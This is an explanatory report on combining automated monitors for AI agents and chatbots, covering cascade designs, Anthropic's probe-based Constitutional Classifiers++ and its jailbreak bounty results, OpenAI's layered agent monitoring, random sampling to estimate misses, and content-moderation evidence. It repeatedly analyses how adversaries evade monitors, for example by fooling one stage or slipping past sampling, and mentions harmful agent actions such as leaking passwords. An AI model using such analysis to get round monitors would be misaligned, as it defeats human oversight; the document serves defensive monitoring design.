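Log entries become more useful as they accumulate. An agent that takes 100 harmless actions a day gets about two entries from single flags by chance. If false alarms were spread evenly, fewer than one in 10,000 such agents would get ten or more, so the company could review any agent that reached ten. In practice, an agent with an unusual but legitimate job might reach ten every day. Gosmar and Dahl had this problem when they tested their behavioural monitor on 100 longer conversations. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones but also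 flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had good reason to repeat a question. They recommend passing its flags to the language model or the system's coordinator as evidence instead of letting it decide alone.

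## Screening in stages

An arbiter that checks only split verdicts costs little because it handles few actions. A cascade saves money in a similar way with just two monitors. A cheap monitor checks every action, and an expensive one checks only the actions the first one flags. If an alert requires a flag from both, the cascade follows the all-agree rule. Skipping the other actions loses no alerts, because a flag from the second monitor alone could not have raised one.

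In the running example, monitor B would check 10,079 actions a day instead of 1,000,000. If the two monitors' errors were unrelated, the pair would still catch 64 harmful actions and raise about 100 false alarms. The command monitor in Claude Code is a cascade of this kind, with a quick check and a slower one.

Screening in stages saves almost no work under the any-flag rule. Monitor B could skip only the actions that monitor A had already flagged, since those raise an alert whatever B does, and would still have to check the other 989,921. A developer who can't afford to run a good monitor on every action is therefore pushed towards the all-agree rule, even if missed harm is the bigger worry.

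### Setting the first threshold

A cascade can't catch harmful actions that its first stage misses. If the first stage misses 20 of the day's 100 harmful actions, the cascade catches at most 80, even with a perfect second stage. Developers therefore set a loose threshold for the first stage, where a false alarm only leads to one more automated check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* similarly argues that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage of a chatbot's monitoring because the system escalates the flagged conversations instead of refusing them.

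To see how much the first threshold matters, suppose the company has a weak, cheap monitor and a strong one that costs three times as much. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. Harmful actions score an average of 2 points higher than harmless ones on the cheap monitor and 4 points higher on the strong one. The monitors' errors are unrelated, and the whole system is limited to 100 false alarms a day. The company adjusts the second threshold to stay within that limit, whatever share of actions the first stage passes on.

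| Share of actions passed on | Harmful actions that reach the second stage | Harmful actions caught | Cost, relative to the costly monitor on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 35 | 34% |
| 10% | 76 | 63 | 43% |
| 30% | 93 | 67 | 63% |
| Everything (no first stage) | 100 | 61 | 100% |

Passing on 10% instead of 1% catches 28 more harmful actions and raises the cost by about a quarter. Passing on 30% catches only four more than that. The 30% cascade also beats the costly monitor working alone, because the cheap monitor's verdict adds evidence and clears 70% of the harmless actions, which lets the second stage use a lower threshold.

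A loose first threshold isn't always best, though. The company's original monitors, A and B, are equally accurate. With the same budget of 100 false alarms, they catch 64 harmful actions if each flags 1% of harmless actions. If A instead sends 10% of harmless actions on to B, B has to be so strict that the pair catches only about 52. Loosening the first stage helps when the second monitor is much more accurate than the first, which is usually why it costs more to run.

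### Working out the cost

Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost of one check by each stage, and r the share of actions that the first stage passes on. The average cost per action is:

c₁ + r · c₂

If the first stage costs a third as much per input as the second and passes on 10% of inputs, the two stages together cost 43% as much as running the second stage on everything (0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433). The first stage accounts for 77% of that total (0.333 / 0.433).

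So most of the money goes on the cheap monitor. Halving the share of actions passed to the second stage, from 10% to 5%, would cut the total cost only from 43% to 38%, and would miss more harmful actions. Halving the price of the first stage would cut the total to 27% without missing any more, provided the replacement monitor was as good.

For the same reason, a cascade can cost more than the second stage alone. It costs less only if c₁ is below (1 − r) · c₂. If the first stage costs 80% as much as the second and passes on 30% of actions, the cascade costs 10% more than the second stage alone.

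If the thresholds stay the same, the order of the stages changes the total cost but not which actions raise an alert. The total is lower when the first monitor is the one with the lower cost per action cleared, c / (1 − r). Here that is 0.333 / 0.9 = 0.37 for the cheap monitor and just over 1 for the costly one.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It checks chatbot conversations rather than an agent's actions, but the design problem is the same. Almost all the traffic is harmless, and a few users work hard to get past the monitors.

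The system it replaced, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. Either could block a conversation, as under the any-flag rule. But each classifier checked only half of the exchange, so they could both miss a harmful reply that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that checks the reply together with the question, in batches, as the model writes it. This was more robust but needed 50% more compute.

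They then put a smaller model in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as a newer version of that classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, as in the case worked out above. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier tests, without requiring a low false alarm rate. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. Much of that reduction came from the newer classifier, which used a third as much compute as the old one even without a first stage.

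#### A probe as the first stage

Since the first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, the final version replaces it with a nearly free probe on the activations of the model writing the reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation needed for Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

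On real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. With c₁ near zero, the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, compared with 43% before. This eightfold reduction matches the reported one. Compared with the original exchange classifier, compute use fell about 40-fold. According to Anthropic, the safeguards would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 system added 23.7%.

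The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. For each exchange that the probe escalates, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits (logarithms of odds), so this is a weighted sum like those in the section on voting. Suppose, for illustration, that the system refuses at a final score of 2 or more. An exchange with a probe score of 5 and a classifier score of −1 gets 2.3, and the system refuses it even though the classifier alone rated it as more likely harmless than not. An exchange with scores of 1 and 3 gets 1.9 and goes through. The all-agree rule therefore applies only to the first step, where an exchange goes through if the probe doesn't escalate it. After escalation, a high score from one stage can outweigh a low score from the other. Reusing the probe's score needs no extra computation.

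The evidence for combining the scores comes from a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. Each classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. The probe and the larger text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two text classifiers together, which take more compute to run. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

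This evidence that a probe and a text monitor make different mistakes is more direct than that from the agent studies in the section on correlated errors. However, the exchanges were all attempted attacks, so the correlation doesn't show whether the false alarms overlap. The researchers also chose the weights that worked best on the test set, which inflates every combination's results. The effect is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. In a cascade the second stage can clear most of these, though the probe still supplies 55% of the final score.

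#### How well it worked

Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, without letting it act. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system in the 2025 paper. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, which would clear more than 99% of them and refuse 500.

To test robustness, Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

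| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then weighted combination | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

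The fall in compute is too large to doubt. The other improvements are less clear. The older design in this table refused 0.073% of queries rather than 0.38%, so most of the fall in refusals came before the cascade. The final version also refuses slightly more queries than the cascade with a small model in front. These figures count all refusals, including any that were correct.

The counts of vulnerabilities are small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade before it, testers making 198,000 attempts would find one or none about half the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system in the table, they would do so about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, and chance is less likely to explain that difference. But the rates aren't strictly comparable, because the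 systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

The safer conclusion is that moving to a cascade did not noticeably weaken the safeguards. This was far from certain, because an attacker has to get past only one stage and the first is normally the weakest. Anthropic thinks the probe helps here, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in comparable detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

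### Longer chains

Two stages are enough when the second can make a final decision. Monitoring an agent's work may take more, because a reviewer may need to read the surrounding files to understand a suspicious command. As of October 2026, OpenAI's internal monitoring system has four automated layers, from activation probes to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Its stated aim is to let people step in before an incident escalates.

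Some arithmetic shows why a developer might want that many layers. Suppose a chain has four automated stages, and each passes on 95% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless actions that reach it. (These rates are made up and aren't OpenAI's.)

| Stage | Actions it checks in a day | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 2 | about 100,000 | 95 |
| 3 | about 10,000 | 90 |
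| 4 | about 1,090 | 86 |
| People | about 180 | 81 |

The fourth stage could cost 900 times as much per case as the first and still use no more of the total budget than the first, so it could use an agent that spends a long time on each case. People receive 81 harmful actions and about 100 false alarms. That is 17 more harmful actions than the company's two monitors catch with the same number of false alarms.

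The 10% assumption is weak for later stages, such as an arbiter, because they receive only the harder cases. If each stage after the first passes on 40% of the harmless actions it receives, people get about 6,400 false alarms a day instead of 100.

Misses add up along the chain too. Each stage in the example looks good by itself at 95%, yet 19 harmful actions never reach a person. One stage's flag rate doesn't account for attacks that it flags but a later stage dismisses. It is more informative to run known harmful cases through the whole chain and count how many reach a person.

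OpenAI says it evaluates its own system with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents include only harm that somebody noticed, which biases the test in the monitors' favour if most of the incidents were found through their own alerts. Simulated attacks and red-teaming avoid this bias but cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to try. An audit of current traffic can find harm that nobody expected, provided it includes activity that the monitors didn't flag.

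### Sampling what the first stage let through

A developer who reviews only alerts can learn how many are correct, but not how many harmful actions raised no alert. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients with a positive scan, they never find out how many cancers the scan missed, so it appears to have missed none.

The remedy is to send a random share of the unflagged actions to the second stage along with the flagged ones. Suppose the company's first stage passes on 10% of actions and catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. About 900,000 actions a day go unflagged, with five harmful ones among them. The company sends a random 5% of these, or 45,000, to a second stage that catches 80% of harmful actions. People then confirm what it flags. The number of misses follows from what they find:

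misses = harmful actions found in the sample / (sampling rate × second stage's detection rate)

Here the divisor is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so each harmful action found in the sample represents 25 that the first stage missed. The sampling has to be random, because if the company checked only the actions that somebody found odd, it would have no sampling rate to divide by.

With so few harmful actions, the estimate takes a long time to become useful. The company finds one missed action every five days on average, so on a typical day it finds none. A single day's count of zero is very weak evidence because, at the usual 95% level, it is consistent with a true average of up to three finds a day. Three finds would represent 75 misses, so after one day without a find the company can't rule out that its first stage catches only 56% of harmful actions.

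After 30 days, it would have found about six:

- The estimate is 6 / 0.04 = 150 misses, or five a day, which is correct.
- The 95% interval for a count of six runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, which means between 2 and 11 misses a day.
- The first stage's detection rate is therefore somewhere between 90% and 98%.

A full year of sampling would narrow this to between 94% and 96%, but by then the company will probably have replaced both its agents and its monitors. If harm were ten times rarer, with ten harmful actions a day and one miss every two days, a month's sample would more likely than not contain no confirmed misses.

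The second stage also raises false alarms on the sample. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it flags about 450 harmless actions a day among the 45,000. People would have to review roughly 2,250 false alarms for each missed harmful action they found. A stricter threshold would reduce this work but would also lower the detection rate in the formula, so each harmful action found would represent more missed ones and the estimate would become less certain.

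The 80% detection rate can cause a larger error. It measures the second stage's performance on harmful actions in general, but the harmful actions in the sample are those the first stage missed, which are probably harder to detect. If the second stage catches only 40% of them, the company will find half as many as it should and conclude that the first stage misses 2.5 a day instead of five. A larger sample won't correct this. The company would have to test the second stage on known harmful actions that the first stage misses, or have people read part of the sample without a monitor's help. Reading 45,000 actions at five minutes each would take about 470 people an eight-hour day.

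#### Sampling some actions more than others

If the first stage produces a score, the company can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses seem most likely. It might send on 25% of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions and 2.5% of the other 800,000, which would keep the total at 45,000 a day. The company then has to weight each miss it finds by the inverse of its group's sampling rate, so a miss among the low scores counts ten times as much as one among the high scores.

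If four of the five daily misses have high scores, the company finds about four times as many as before, but the margin of error shrinks by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the few low-scoring misses it finds. If only two of the five have high scores, the margin of error is about 13% wider than with plain random sampling. An adversary who has learned to look harmless to the first stage would get a low score, so sampling more heavily near the threshold works better for finding accidents than for finding deliberate evasion.

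#### What the sample costs

In the cascade that starts with a small model, a 5% sample raises the share reaching the second stage from 10% to 14.5% and increases the total cost by about 10%. With a nearly free probe that sends 5.5% to the second stage, the same sample raises that share by 4.7 percentage points and the total cost by 86%. A developer with a very cheap first stage may prefer a 0.5% sample, which adds about 9% to the cost, but each miss found would then represent ten times as many misses as in a 5% sample.

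The sample catches some harm directly, though only one action every five days in the example. It matters more against an adversary who has found a reliable way past the first stage and keeps using it. With a 5% sample and a second stage that catches 80% of harmful actions, each such action has a 4% chance of detection. If these chances are independent, the adversary has about a 50% chance of being caught within 17 actions and about a 98% chance within 100. An adversary who needs only one action still has a 96% chance of going undetected.

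## Evidence from content moderation

Social media platforms have combined automated monitors for longer than developers of AI agents have, and on far more cases. A user's post corresponds to an agent's action, and removing the post corresponds to blocking the action. Platforms often use both rules at different stages. A flag from any one classifier or user can bring a post to the platform's attention, as under the any-flag rule. Some posts then need a second opinion before the platform removes them, as under the all-agree rule.

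Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to check new posts and also lets users report them. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* (2024), the software decides the clear cases and sends others to human reviewers. Another Meta system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends a case to more reviewers to get a majority vote. The number of reviews depends partly on how many people have seen the post and how much harm it could do.

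### Cross-check

Meta's strictest requirement for agreement is a programme called cross-check, which it started in 2013 to prevent the most damaging wrongful removals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and advises the company, described the programme in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. Meta told the Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

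Meta's cross-check programme gives extra reviews to posts by users on a list. In October 2021 the list covered about 660,000 users and other entities, including politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. If Meta's ordinary process finds that a listed user's post breaks the rules, the post stays up while a regional team reviews it. If that team agrees, a more specialised team reviews it again. Difficult cases can go on to lawyers and policy experts, and then to senior management, for up to five reviews including the first. A single verdict of "not violating" ends the process, and the post stays up.

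This is the all-agree rule, and it misses many violating posts even with careful reviewers. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of violating posts and their errors are independent. Two extra reviewers would together confirm 81% of the violating posts that the ordinary process had found, and four would confirm only 66%.

The Board was more concerned about the delay. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so a removal after five days prevents little of the harm. In one case, a football star with more than 100 million followers posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The post stayed up for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times.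 Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews.

In 2021 Meta added a second part to cross-check, which covers posts by any user. An algorithm picks out planned removals that look risky for review, for instance because they are likely to be mistakes or because the post will reach many people. If no reviewer gets to such a post within two to four days, Meta removes it as planned, whereas an unreviewed post by a listed user stays up indefinitely.

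Reviewers in this second part overturned about 80% of the planned removals in early 2022 and about 70% a few months later. For listed users, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. These rates suggest that the extra reviews prevented many mistakes but don't prove it, because a reviewer who cleared every post would overturn 100% of removals. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The high rates are also weak evidence about Meta's ordinary removals, because the algorithm is designed to select probable mistakes.

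The Board recommended removing or hiding a post during the extra reviews if the first review found a severe violation. The final decision would still require agreement, but the post would no longer gather views in the meantime.

### Meta's changes in 2025

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day. It estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals were mistaken, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists several of the steps it took:

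- It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them.
- It gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate.
- It raised the thresholds at which its systems remove a post.
- It required several layers of review before some removals.

Meta also used language models as a second opinion. If a model is highly confident that a post in the review queue breaks no rule, Meta can take the post out of the queue. In those cases, removing a post requires the model's agreement too.

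By the end of March 2025, enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the fall at more than 75%, measured weekly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, reporting that precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content users produced. Both findings can be true because most posts are harmless. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* still counts at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or about 570,000 a day combined. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

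This is weak evidence for second opinions because Meta made other changes at the same time. It loosened some of its rules about what users may say and, for less severe violations, began to rely more on users to report a post before it acted. Looser rules and fewer searches for violations both lead to fewer removals, and so to fewer mistaken ones, even if reviewers judge each case as before. The digital rights group SMEX and the trade site Social Media Today both made this objection.

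Rough arithmetic supports them. Worldwide removals fell by a third, from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta's free expression shift slashes content takedowns as harmful posts increase*. If the share of removals that were mistaken had stayed the same, mistakes would also have fallen by a third. For mistakes to halve, that share would also have had to fall by a quarter, for example from 15% to about 11%. The comparison is inexact because the fall in mistakes is for the US alone and the removals may include spam.

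The later figures also suggest that fewer removals contributed to the fall in mistakes. If the share of removals that were mistaken fell from 20%, the top of Meta's original estimate, to 10%, that alone would have cut mistakes by 50%. For mistakes to fall by 75%, Meta must also have halved the number of removals. If the share was already close to 10% in December 2024, almost all of the fall came from removing less.

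Switching off the worst classifiers, raising thresholds and asking for a second review would each have raised precision, so any real improvement could be due to one or more of them. Meta could isolate the effect of the second review by sending a random half of flagged posts to one reviewer and the other half to two, while changing nothing else. Its quarterly reports include no such comparison.

### What happened to harmful content

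Precision also leaves out the harmful posts that a platform never flags. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, a 2023 paper on the EU's law for online platforms, argues that platforms should report precision and detection together to show the effect of their thresholds. Detection is harder to measure because it takes a random sample of all posts, not just flagged ones. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), human annotators checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky, a smaller social network, had flagged. They agreed with about 84% of the flags, but their check couldn't show what the service had missed.

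Meta publishes a figure called prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. It estimates this from samples that reviewers label, much as the company in the running example would check a sample of unflagged actions. Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of harm. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
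|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to its detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

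Meta also reported an increase in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to changes it had made to reduce mistakes. This is the best evidence in the reports that fewer false alarms led to more misses. The size of the effect is unclear, because the later jump to 0.19–0.20% came largely from a change in how reviewers labelled the samples.

The other increases are smaller or harder to interpret. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts in March. Meta's automated detection of bullying fell by 12% in the same quarter, according to Social Media Today. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again attributes the rise to labelling.

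Steady prevalence is also weaker evidence than it seems. When a platform loosens a rule, the posts it now permits stop counting as violations. Prevalence can then stay the same or fall while users see more of the material the old rule prohibited.

In 2026 Meta got better results by improving the monitors themselves. Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of the year, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes an early test in which AI systems found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Switching between the any-flag and all-agree rules with fixed thresholds can't improve both error rates. However, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports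 that language models have already replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests. If the classifier that flags a post and the model that gives the second opinion are similar, their agreement will be weaker evidence than agreement between a classifier and a person.

### Comparisons of combined classifiers

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests the rules more cleanly than Meta's reports do, because it applies each rule to the same classifiers and the same spam text messages. The researchers trained seven classifiers of different types and measured how much ordinary spam each rule caught with the best three, the best five and all seven.

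| Classifiers | Any-flag | Majority | All-agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Five | 99.7% | 95.9% | 69.6% |
| Seven | 99.7% | 89.0% | 51.0% |

The best classifier alone caught 99.0% of this spam, so the any-flag rule could catch little more. The weaker classifiers made the other two rules perform much worse. With four of them included, the majority vote scored ten points below the best classifier alone.

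The results changed greatly when the researchers disguised the spam to evade detection. The any-flag rule with all seven classifiers still caught the great majority of it, the majority vote missed most of it, and the all-agree rule caught almost none. This fits the earlier argument that an adversary needs to fool only one monitor under the all-agree rule.

However, the any-flag rule's false alarm rate also rose, from 2.9% with three classifiers to 11.4% with seven. The 11.4% figure conflicts with the paper's separate false alarm rates for the seven classifiers, which add up to only 6.4%. An any-flag rule's false alarm rate can't exceed that sum on the same messages, so either the figures come from different test runs or one of them is wrong.

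Salman and colleagues also tested classifiers published by others, with consistent results. The any-flag rule caught 93% of spam with a false alarm rate of 0.8% when it combined three of these classifiers. Adding two more raised the share of spam caught to 98%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 13.8%. One of the two added classifiers had a false alarm rate of 13% alone, so it accounts for nearly all of the increase. A developer who got these results should replace or retune that classifier before giving up on the any-flag rule.

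The study used fixed thresholds and measured false alarms only for the any-flag rule, so it can't show which rule detects the most at a given false-alarm rate. Its advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It recommends a majority or all-agree rule, or at most an any-flag rule with few classifiers, for bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a real message can lock someone out of an account. It recommends the any-flag rule with five or seven classifiers for channels full of marketing.

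A single overcautious monitor can cause even more false flags on social media posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested language models on a random set of posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of the posts with one set of examples in its prompt and 55% with another, while Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%. An any-flag rule that included Gemma 3 with the second set of examples would flag at least 55% of posts, and the annotators would have flagged at most about 4% of those.

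Under the all-agree rule, a combination can detect no more harmful items than its least sensitive monitor does. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but their detection rates varied more. One of them, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in one test collection. Any all-agree combination that included it would have missed those items too.

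Requiring agreement removes most false alarms. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini looked for bullying in 5,080 YouTube comments. They unanimously flagged only 12 comments that human reviewers considered harmless. In these cases, all three seem to have mistaken slang or emotional words for abuse, so a fourth language model might well have flagged the comments too.

The choice is easier when a false alarm does little harm. *MONET* (2026), a collection of images for training AI models, excludes any image flagged by at least one of three detectors for sexual and other unsafe images. This rule removed 1.19 million images and left 118.6 million. Losing some harmless images was an accepted tradeoff, and nobody lost a post or an account.

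*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) compares the rules for detecting groups of researchers who secretly help one another's papers get accepted. The any-flag rule found about 80% of the colluders. A majority vote found only about 20%, but a larger share of the people it flagged were colluders. The all-agree rule flagged so few people that its precision varied widely from test to test. The paper suggests using the people flagged by the any-flag rule as a first list of suspects, which is similar to how platforms use classifiers and user reports.

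### What carries over to AI agents

Harm is much more common in content moderation than in the running example. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of the random posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, whereas only 0.01% of actions in the running example are harmful. If the company's two monitors, with unrelated errors, checked posts of which 2.4% were harmful, moving from the all-agree rule to the any-flag rule would add between three and four reviews for each extra catch, instead of about 620. A platform can therefore use the any-flag rule in situations where it would create too many reviews for an agent developer with similar monitors.

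False alarms also usually do more harm in content moderation than in agent monitoring. A wrongful removal silences a user and may lead to the loss of their account, which is why Meta, like Apple with its second hash, wanted more than one check before acting. An agent that a monitor wrongly blocks can usually try another route, so the case for requiring monitors to agree is weaker, unless each alert goes to a person or shuts the agent down.

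Missed harms are harder to correct with AI agents than with posts. A harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up, so removing it late still prevents some of the harm, and users who see it can report it. An agent can delete a database or leak a password in one step, and nobody may see it happen. Platforms also learn about false alarms from appeals. In early 2025, fewer users appealed Meta's decisions and Meta restored fewer posts, which supports its claim that it was making fewer mistakes. Agent developers instead have to look for both misses and false alarms through testing and sampling.

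The delays in cross-check are easier to avoid with agents. Meta's reviewers took days to check content that was already public. A monitor can check an agent's command before it runs, and a second model can check it within seconds. If the second check is late, the developer can hold irreversible actions and let reversible ones that look harmless go ahead.

Meta's reports also show what a developer should record when changing a combining rule. To interpret a fall in false alarms, the developer needs to know how many actions the monitors blocked before and after the change. The developer also needs estimates of the harm that got through in each period, made with the same definition of harm and the same labelling instructions. Otherwise, as with violent content on Facebook, it may be hard to tell the effect of a new rule from the effect of a change in measurement.
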